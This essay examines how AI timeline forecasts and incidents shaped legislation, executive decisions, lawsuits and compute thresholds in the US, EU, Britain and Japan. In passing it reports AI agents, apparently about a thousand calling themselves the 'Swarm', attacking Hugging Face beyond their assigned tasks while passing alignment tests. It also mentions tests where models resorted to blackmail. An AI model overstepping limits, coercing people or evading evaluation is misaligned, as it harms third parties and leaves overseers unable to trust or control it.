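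The House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate was considering a weaker version. Amodei had argued in The New York Times that ten years was far too long because AI could fundamentally change the world within two. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Amodei's forecast bore directly on the length of the ban, but it probably didn't decide the vote. Governors objected to losing their powers, and some senators wanted to keep state laws that protected children and musicians. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene didn't rely on a forecast either; she opposed the provision because nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

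### JD Vance and the question of a pause

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior politician known to have read *AI 2027*. In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who had just interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper but didn't know whether the government could pause development. He said that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves enslaved to AI that China controlled. He also hoped that Pope Leo would provide moral guidance on AI (Catholic News Agency, 2025).

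On one reading, the scenario had prompted him to think about a pause. In February he had told an international AI meeting in Paris that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Shivaram 2025). Three months later he treated a pause as something a government might have to consider, and admitted that he had no answer.

On the other reading, his position had not changed. His objection was standard in Washington and much older than the scenario. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz warned in 2016 that the United States might cede leadership in AI to China. The scenario, in which China steals the leading model, may even have strengthened the objection.

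The interview doesn't show whether *AI 2027* influenced Vance. Douthat brought up the pause, and a vice president who had never heard of the scenario could have given the same reply. The May interview is also hard to compare with the Paris speech, which was prepared and addressed to foreign governments. Unscripted remarks about a pause from before April 2025 would be a much better comparison, and his staff's notes on the scenario would also help. Two months after the interview, the administration's AI Action Plan called it "imperative" to win the race. The public evidence so far puts *AI 2027* on the first rung of the ladder with Vance, or perhaps the second, since he referred to it in public, but doesn't show that it changed a decision.

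### How many lawmakers talk about AGI

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post from January 2026, estimated that about 20 of the 535 members of Congress take AGI seriously. Its writer used one AI model to search for each member's public statements and another to score them, then checked many of the quotations by hand. The search found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members.

The scores are noisy. Eric Burlison made the list for saying that AI would probably be among the most consequential technologies of the century, which many people believe without expecting AGI. The remarks quoted for Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda both come from the June 2025 hearing, so the count partly depends on who sat on the committee that invited Clark and Beall. No listed member is quoted naming METR, Epoch AI or *AI 2027*. Members who say whose warnings worry them mention people who built the technology,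 such as Geoffrey Hinton.

The post covers only one point in time, and nobody appears to have published a count over time of hearings that mention AGI or particular forecasters. Lobbying data are a rough substitute, since they measure companies' interest in Congress more directly than Congress's interest in AI. *Generative Influence*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that the number of people lobbying Congress and federal agencies on AI was flat from 2020 to 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. By 2025 it had passed 3,500, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The rise began just after ChatGPT came out and two years before *AI 2027*, so it is hard to see how that scenario could have started it.

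The table sets some of the main events in Congress beside the AI news of the time.

| Date | AI news | In Congress | Forecast raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | ChatGPT eight months old | Senate hearing on AI oversight | Amodei: biological attacks possible by 2025 or 2026 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic publishes tests in which models resort to blackmail | House China committee hearing | Clark: powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 |
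| April 2026 | Anthropic announces its Mythos model | House roundtable on AI | None reported |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked another company | Two bills to control advanced models | None reported |
| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra | Proposed ban on superintelligence | Company leaders' warnings |
| September 30, 2026 | OpenAI's report on the July attack, published earlier that month or shortly before | Senate hearing | Kokotajlo: even odds of automated AI research by the end of 2028 |

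Every row includes AI news, partly because there is always some AI news. A fair test would be to search all hearing transcripts for a fixed list of terms, month by month, and compare the weeks after a prominent forecast with the weeks after a model release.

### Models and incidents in 2026

At the House roundtable on April 16, 2026, members of both parties told company executives and academics their fears about AI. Many brought up Mythos, which Anthropic was offering only to selected customers because of its apparent ability to break into banks and government agencies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would act and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire", though he meant the ten years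 figuratively. The account cites no outside forecast, and the apparent abilities of Mythos were enough to alarm lawmakers without one.

The House China committee received trend data the same day, in written testimony that Mahmood (2026) gave on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. The testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, cited Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Mahmood argued that independent innovation was unlikely to produce such a steady gap, and that the gap pointed to copying, mainly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. But a steady gap could also arise if Chinese companies got good chips later or learned from published American research. Mahmood used the trend as evidence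 about the past and did not extend it to a future date.

The incident that influenced Congress most was a July 11 attack on Hugging Face, the main online library of AI models. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes it as the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own.

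Lawmakers had proposed two bills by July 23, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models. The other bill, from six House members of both parties, would require developers of the most powerful models to have accredited outsiders audit their security. The following week, Senator Maria Cantwell cited the OpenAI incident at a hearing on telecommunications networks to argue that federal experts should lead the testing of such models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

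Two days is very little time to design a system of accredited auditors, so the sponsors probably had some of the text ready. If so, the attack explains the timing of the announcement better than the content of the bills. Earlier worries, including forecasts, may have shaped the drafts, and dated versions from the spring would help show whether they did.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI after the company published its internal investigation of the incident. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in his letter to Sam Altman, he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and cited three Anthropic researchers who had put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent. The attack gave Hawley grounds for an inquiry, and the researchers' estimate made his letter more alarming.

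Companies were also lobbying Congress at the time. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI lobbied for mandatory national safety rules and contacted congressional offices on September 9 to urge them to act. A member who changed position that month might have been responding to the attack, the researchers or the lobbyists.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony

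Kokotajlo testified to Hawley's subcommittee on September 30 and published his speech as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He gave AI companies about a 50 percent chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028. His median for AGI, a later milestone, was about 2030. Once AI research was automated, he said, people would be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was happening.

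He used the Hugging Face attack more as evidence that automated research would be dangerous than as evidence of when it would arrive. About a thousand AI agents, calling themselves the "Swarm", had taken part. They had recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, yet their scores had looked reasonable on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's goals match its developers' intentions. With automated research, he said, companies would run swarms hundreds of times larger. The attack supports his claim that such tests can miss a problem, but it provides little evidence of whether automation will come in 2028 or 2035. On timing, he offered only his own estimate and the observation that AI already wrote almost all the code at the leading companies.

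He asked for more openness, since OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on site. He also asked for a cut in the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research, from about half to perhaps 10 percent. If Congress ordered that cut and it worked, automated research would arrive later than he had forecast. As a way to check, he said that a real slowdown would bend the trend lines at both companies downward.

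The senators could have heard a similar date from the industry, since Jack Clark's forecast in May had also run to the end of 2028. Hawley was already convinced that AI needed strict oversight. Committee leaders choose most of the witnesses, so a forecast at a hearing may reflect what the chair already believed.

### From testimony to bill text

Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act a year before Kokotajlo testified. The bill would have the Energy Department test the most advanced models, including for signs that people could lose control of them, and would bar developers from releasing a model without taking part. Three months before they introduced it, Beall had asked the House for a classified testing program of this kind. But the two senators had proposed licensing advanced AI in 2023, so they can't have got the basic idea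 from his testimony or *AI 2027*.

The bill's language about losing control resembles that of many AI scenarios. But its threshold, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, had already been used in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and did not come from an AI timeline.

Chip controls depend even less on forecasts. The Chip Security Act, which the China committee's chairman promoted at the June 2025 hearing, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. As introduced, it set a deadline of 180 days after enactment and took its list of chips from existing export rules. Beall's main number in support of the bill was an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, which again concerns the past. Members who expected ordinary military competition had enough reason to vote for the bill, though a belief that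 powerful AI was 18 months away would have made it more urgent.

Members of both parties defend such bills as ways to win the race with China, but they also cite the race in support of opposite policies. In the examples Roll Call collected, Republicans used it to argue for lighter regulation and more coal power, while a leading Democrat used it to argue against the administration's chip sales to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the story of a race is "used to unlock" policies that people should judge on their merits. Since politicians use the same argument for so many policies, it is unlikely to have determined any one of them.

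Senator Bernie Sanders has used forecasts more openly. In October 2025 his committee staff used ChatGPT to estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. That December he called for a moratorium on new data centers. But the wider push for limits came largely from concern about household electricity bills. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* describes Senator Elizabeth Warren's inquiry into whether data centers were driving up electricity costs, and similar worries behind state and local proposals. Official forecasts of electricity demand, which had already raised capacity prices, may therefore have built more support for a moratorium than any AI timeline did.

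In September 2026 Sanders went further and announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He based his case on company leaders' admissions that they might lose control of the technology, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He spoke on the day OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. A ban makes sense only to someone who thinks superintelligence is possible, so the proposal depended on a forecast of some kind. That forecast did not need a date, because the ban would be permanent.

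None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, so no forecast seems to have changed the law through them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a chip-location bill in March, which is further than most AI bills get. The bills' sponsors may still have influenced companies, which sometimes change their behavior to prevent a law from passing.

### A lawsuit built on the companies' own warnings

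After the Hugging Face attack, Public Citizen told Congress that lawmakers had a "narrowing window" to act before a worse disaster and warned against treating the attack as an isolated anomaly. On November 12, 2026, it and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

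The plaintiffs had a legal reason to quote executives instead of independent forecasters. Courts generally allow a plaintiff to use a company leader's statements as evidence against the company. An outside scenario such as *AI 2027* would normally need an expert witness to defend it, and the companies could attack its methods with less awkwardness than they could attack a warning by their own chief executive.

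The warnings don't prove the case, however. An estimate of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is an opinion about the future, and a judge asked to stop an industry will want evidence about how the harm would happen and whether an order would prevent it. California's unfair competition law also generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, which a forecast of extinction can't establish.

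If the plaintiffs won, the executives' warnings would be self-defeating, because they would have helped to prevent the harm they described. The same warnings may also have helped the companies raise money, since a technology that could threaten humanity sounds powerful enough to be very valuable. A single public statement could therefore speed up AI development by attracting investors and also slow it down by helping a lawsuit succeed.

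The suit may also discourage executives from giving estimates of the risk, because plaintiffs will quote them. Securities lawyers have a similar reason to keep dates out of a prospectus. If executives stop giving estimates, lawmakers, who have relied heavily on company leaders for their forecasts, would have to get more of them from people like Kokotajlo.

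## AI forecasts in national strategies, rules and executive decisions

Presidents, ministers and regulators can often act on a forecast without a vote by the legislature. They also leave a fairly good record of their reasons in speeches and official plans and, after leaving office, on podcasts.

| Decision | Date | Forecast and its source | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on chip sales to China | October 2022 | More computing power will keep improving AI (scaling-law research) | Military competition with China |
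| US reporting rule for models above 10^26 operations | October 2023 | Larger models are coming (no source given) | Alarm about GPT-4 |
| EU duties for models above 10^25 operations | Agreed December 2023 | None needed, since leading models already qualified | Alarm about GPT-4 |
| British plan for 20 times more public computing | January 2025 | Training compute will grow 10,000-fold in five years (trend data) | Existing shortage of computers for researchers |
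| US order on AI data centers | January 2025 | Developers will want 5-gigawatt sites by about 2028 (White House officials) | Companies already seeking land and power |
| US AI Action Plan | July 2025 | No dated forecast | Rivalry with China, new president |
| EU budget proposal | July 2025 | AI will approach human reasoning in 2026 (company chiefs) | Earlier plans to make Europe more competitive |
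| US Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | No dated forecast | New models and an AI-run cyberattack |

### Von der Leyen and the EU budget

On May 20, 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used an AI forecast to argue for a more flexible EU budget. She said that when governments negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would not "approach human reasoning" until around 2050, but that now "we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

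Critics asked the Commission for the basis of this claim. After a lengthy process, the Commission disclosed that von der Leyen had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI (The National, 2025). All three run companies that profit when governments expect rapid progress in AI. Official records of where a politician's forecast came from are rare.

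On November 10, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, calling the executives' remarks she had relied on marketing (MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A Commission spokesperson replied that it was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested (RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). That is hard to reconcile with the speech, although the word "approach" left some room for that reading. The scientists had a good case against her sources, but a forecast from an interested party can still be right. By spring 2026, models in METR's tests were finishing programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, which fits her date much better than 2050.

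She could have made the same argument without the forecast. She complained that the EU had committed 90 percent of its budget in advance and had flexible funds worth less than 4 percent. She gave AI as one example of why that was too rigid, along with storms, floods and heatwaves. She also cited the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Eight weeks later, the Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. It included €51.5 billion for "digital leadership", five times as much as two current programs combined, according to Open Future's *A First Look at the EU's Budget Proposal* (2025). The money would come from a new European Competitiveness Fund. Von der Leyen had announced that fund in her political guidelines of July 2024 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025), so her forecast can't have led to its creation. The forecast could have increased the digital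 share, and drafts from before May 2025 would help show whether it did.

The EU has paid out no money under the proposal. EU leaders failed to agree on the budget on November 27, 2026, even after European Council President António Costa offered a smaller total of €1.78 trillion. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026) describes a dispute over farming, regional aid, defense and the budget's overall size. Talks were due to resume on December 17.

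*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), which criticises the Commission, cites a forecast more closely tied to actual spending. The Commission's April 2025 AI Continent plan said the next generation of models was expected to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and it promoted AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. But von der Leyen had already announced €20 billion for gigafactories in February, three weeks after OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion American Stargate project. Fear of falling behind the United States explains that timing at least as well as a belief in AGI.

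### The 2022 chip controls

A forecast probably had more influence on the export controls that the Biden administration announced on October 7, 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes how the controls stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. ChatGPT came out the following month, so it cannot have prompted the controls.

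Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, said the administration "had a theory" that scaling laws would hold, so AI would improve exponentially and computing power would matter increasingly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he recalled that some colleagues were fully convinced of this, while he probably thought it was a strong possibility.

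Ben Buchanan, who served as Biden's special advisor on AI, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the 2020 scaling-law paper by Amodei and others, then at OpenAI, was the strongest technical signal behind his conviction that large investments would produce more capable models. GPT-3, released a few months later, gave him more evidence. That summer he argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. He published that argument before he joined the government, so the record of it doesn't depend on his memory.

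The wording of the controls also fits his account. The limit on AI chips combined a chip's speed with how quickly it could exchange data with other chips, which matters most when thousands of chips train one model. Officials worried only about nuclear weapons simulations could have relied on the separate supercomputer limits they issued the same day.

Yet Buchanan also said the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". The administration had justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and codebreaking. McGuire said everyone involved expected the policy to be worthwhile whether or not the scaling laws held. If that is right, an official who thought scaling had a 30 percent chance of continuing would have supported the same controls as one who thought it had a 90 percent chance.

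The forecast could still have affected who pushed for the controls, and when. Buchanan described a small group that arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power was crucial, and spent two years getting the controls through the government while most officials were busy with Covid-19, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Without the scaling-law research, this group might not have formed. Other officials might then have proposed similar controls after ChatGPT was released, in which case the forecast brought the policy forward by perhaps a year or two.

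Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, sounded less certain than his staff. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said he had treated transformative AI within a couple of years as a "distinct possibility" that policy had to allow for. He had consulted the heads of the leading AI companies as well as skeptics, investors and academics, and said demonstrations of AI models had made an impression on him. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that in 2022 he organized a planning exercise on an AI arms race with China, which considered outcomes including trade wars, real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI.

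Competition with China was the main alternative explanation for the controls. Sullivan said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he had seen it from the beginning as a defining feature of world politics. The controls covered only the most advanced technology because he feared Chinese retaliation, though Buchanan wanted to go further. The legal method came from the first Trump administration, which had used it in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology.

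Critics attributed more of the policy to AGI than the officials did. The business strategist Paul Triolo, quoted by the Center for AI Policy, complained of a "weird obsession" with the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage. Former officials have a reason to play down AGI, since a policy that makes sense without it is easier to defend. But Buchanan has not hidden his own views. By 2025 he expected transformative AI before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, though that doesn't show how soon he expected it in 2022.

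The controls may also have changed AI progress, the last rung of the ladder. McGuire argues that Chinese companies would have far larger data centers without the controls, and says these companies report being held back by a lack of computing power. However, DeepSeek built R1 despite the controls. To the extent that the controls worked, a US policy motivated by a forecast of rapid AI progress slowed progress in China.

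The second Trump administration loosened chip export controls even though AI kept improving. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, but reversed that decision in July and agreed in December to let China buy the more powerful H200. Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon evidently do not always lead a government to restrict chips.

### Power for data centers, and the AI Action Plan

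On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal land for very large AI data centers. Each department was to pick at least three sites, where data centers were meant to be running by the end of 2027. White House officials projected that by around 2028 leading developers would want sites with as much as 5 gigawatts of capacity for training AI models.

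This projection was close to an input to the decision, since it helped justify the size of the sites and the urgency. Its origin is less clear. OpenAI had promoted 5-gigawatt data centers to the White House in September 2024, so officials may have been repeating a customer's request. Epoch AI had also estimated in August 2024 that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would be feasible by 2030. Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2028 was twice the official one.

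The order would have made sense with a much lower projection. Developers were already struggling to get land, permits and grid connections, and federal sites could help even if each developer wanted only 1 gigawatt. Donald Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, but replaced it with one that also offered federal land and sped up permits for data centers using more than 100 megawatts. The two presidents disagreed about much of AI policy, so their agreement here suggests that companies' demand mattered more than any particular forecast.

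Trump published his AI Action Plan the same day. It recommended faster construction, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI, and gave no date for AGI. Anthropic had told the White House that the industry would need 50 gigawatts by 2027, but the plan did not adopt that figure. Trump had ordered the plan in his first week in office, before METR's chart and *AI 2027* were published. The order already called for removing barriers to American AI leadership, so neither forecast could have set that direction.

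Dean Ball, the plan's lead writer, said in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that superintelligence might be coming soon but that most proposals for governing it were premature. Because he thought nobody could foresee how AI would develop, he preferred "robust" measures that the government was unlikely to regret. Someone could support more power plants and better tests of AI models whether they expected AGI in 2027 or 2045. Ball also did not have final say over the plan, which was issued under the names of more senior officials.

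### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The group was to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Trump had been trying to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence", so the name is little evidence of what he expected from the technology. He said that "many say" it is bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, but he did not name them or give a date.

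The events leading up to the appointment offer a fuller explanation. In April, the apparent hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed lawmakers. In June, US authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds, according to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026). OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI released Astra in September. These events gave even a president with no interest in timelines plenty of reasons to want one person in charge of AI. Choosing the head of national intelligence for the job also fits a concern about security.

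Forecasts may have reached Trump through company executives. He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before and announced that they had signed a voluntary agreement on how to develop the technology. Several of them had predicted AGI within a few years and could have repeated this to him in private. Daniel Kokotajlo had also testified to a Senate subcommittee four days before the task force was announced, but planning a task force with members from several agencies probably took longer than that. No public evidence connects his testimony to Trump's decision.

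The June order to Anthropic is easier to interpret because it concerned models that already existed. Euronews (2026) reports that the European Commission treated the order as further evidence that Europe needed to strengthen its "technological sovereignty". An American decision about current capabilities thus supported the kind of European investment that von der Leyen had defended with a forecast a year earlier.

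In late July the Commission set up a 38-person team, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Under a schedule set in 2024, the Commission was due to gain powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models on August 2, two days after the story appeared. It would therefore have needed enforcement staff even without the growing risks to which the headline attributes the team.

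### Britain's public computers

Britain came closer than the other governments to basing a spending target on a published trend. In January 2025 the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the technology investor Matt Clifford, recommended expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers, at least 20-fold by 2030. The government accepted the recommendation the same day.

Clifford's plan stated that developers trained the leading models of 2024 with 10,000 times more computing power than those of 2019, and that growth was likely to be similar up to 2029. It argued that Britain would have to "run to stand still", expanding public computing just to keep up with demand. It added that a 20-fold expansion would cost less than 20 times as much, because chips were improving. For example, if a pound bought four times as much computing power by 2030, spending would need to rise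 only fivefold.

The forecast is a reason to build more capacity, but not to choose 20-fold over 10-fold or 100-fold. Growth of 10,000-fold in five years is about 6.3-fold a year, while 20-fold is only about 1.8-fold a year. If both happened, Britain's public capacity would shrink 500-fold relative to the computing power used to train a leading model. Clifford presumably chose a number that researchers could use and the Treasury might pay for.

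Britain's earlier decisions also suggest that budgets mattered more than the forecast. In the summer of 2024, the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had not funded them. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh project and promised about £1 billion for the 20-fold expansion. Training compute had been growing rapidly for years before the cancellation and kept growing afterward. The forecast may still have helped officials win money at the 2025 spending review.

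### How 10^25 and 10^26 became legal thresholds

Some rules impose duties on AI developers who train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, measured in total arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations and required companies above it to report their safety tests and security measures to the government. The EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, sets it at 10^25.

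Neither text gives the data behind its threshold. OpenAI never published how much computing power it used for GPT-4, so anyone comparing the model with a threshold needed an outside estimate. Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10^25 put GPT-4 above the European threshold but at only a fifth of the American one.

The two thresholds relied on forecasts to different degrees. The Commission explained that 10^25 would cover the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so setting it required only an estimate of the computing power used to train existing models. Biden's officials chose a threshold that no known model had crossed, which made sense only if they expected developers to keep using more computing power.

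Epoch AI's trend, in which training compute grows four to five times a year, implied that a model would cross the US threshold of 10^26 operations a little over a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. A month earlier, Trump had revoked the executive order that set the threshold, but California used the same number in a 2025 law on advanced models.

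European law also turns a company's own projection into a duty. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations or of learning that it will cross them. Suppose a company plans to train a model for 60 days on 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

20,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (60 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 4.1 × 10^25

The run would pass the threshold after about 15 days, but the company would know this from its plan before the run started. Once the law classes the model as posing systemic risk, the company has to test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The company can argue to the Commission that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests.

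A compute threshold also assumes that models trained with more computing power are more capable and more dangerous. DeepSeek's R1 fits this assumption poorly because it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, although its base model had used only about a third of the computing power that triggers the European duties. This estimate uses the standard rule of thumb, which multiplies six operations by the number of parameters the model uses for each token and by the number of training tokens. For R1's base model, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

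Growth in computing creates the opposite problem, because a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold as technology develops. If it cited such a projection in raising the threshold to 10^26, researchers could count the models that no longer had the extra duties. That count would measure a forecast's effect on a law unusually clearly, as rerunning an electricity auction with a different load forecast does for the auction's results.

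### The same evidence in Europe and Japan

Many governments get data on AI trends from the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts write under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominate members of its advisory panel. The February 2026 edition uses Epoch AI's figures on training compute and METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. It reports that agents can complete, with an 80 percent success rate, some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. METR's better-known figures were several times longer because they require only a 50 percent success rate.

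Officials who use the report have almost certainly seen METR's and Epoch AI's data, and that exposure is the first rung of the ladder. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments have to decide what follows from the trends. Annual publication is also a slow way to report them. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between editions.

Governments can respond very differently to the same information. Japan, for example, had a representative on the panel for the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. The report projected that, if trends continued, developers would be training some models by 2030 with 10,000 times more computing power than was used for the largest models of 2023. Four months later, Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI development and use. The law lets the government investigate harmful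 uses and offer guidance, but sets no compute threshold or fines.

Japan's circumstances can explain much of the difference. Few Japanese companies were likely to train models above 10^25 operations, and the government worried that the country lagged in developing and using AI. But the EU also had few such companies, and it still imposed obligations on foreign developers that sell there. Japan could have done the same on the evidence it had, but it preferred to attract those developers.
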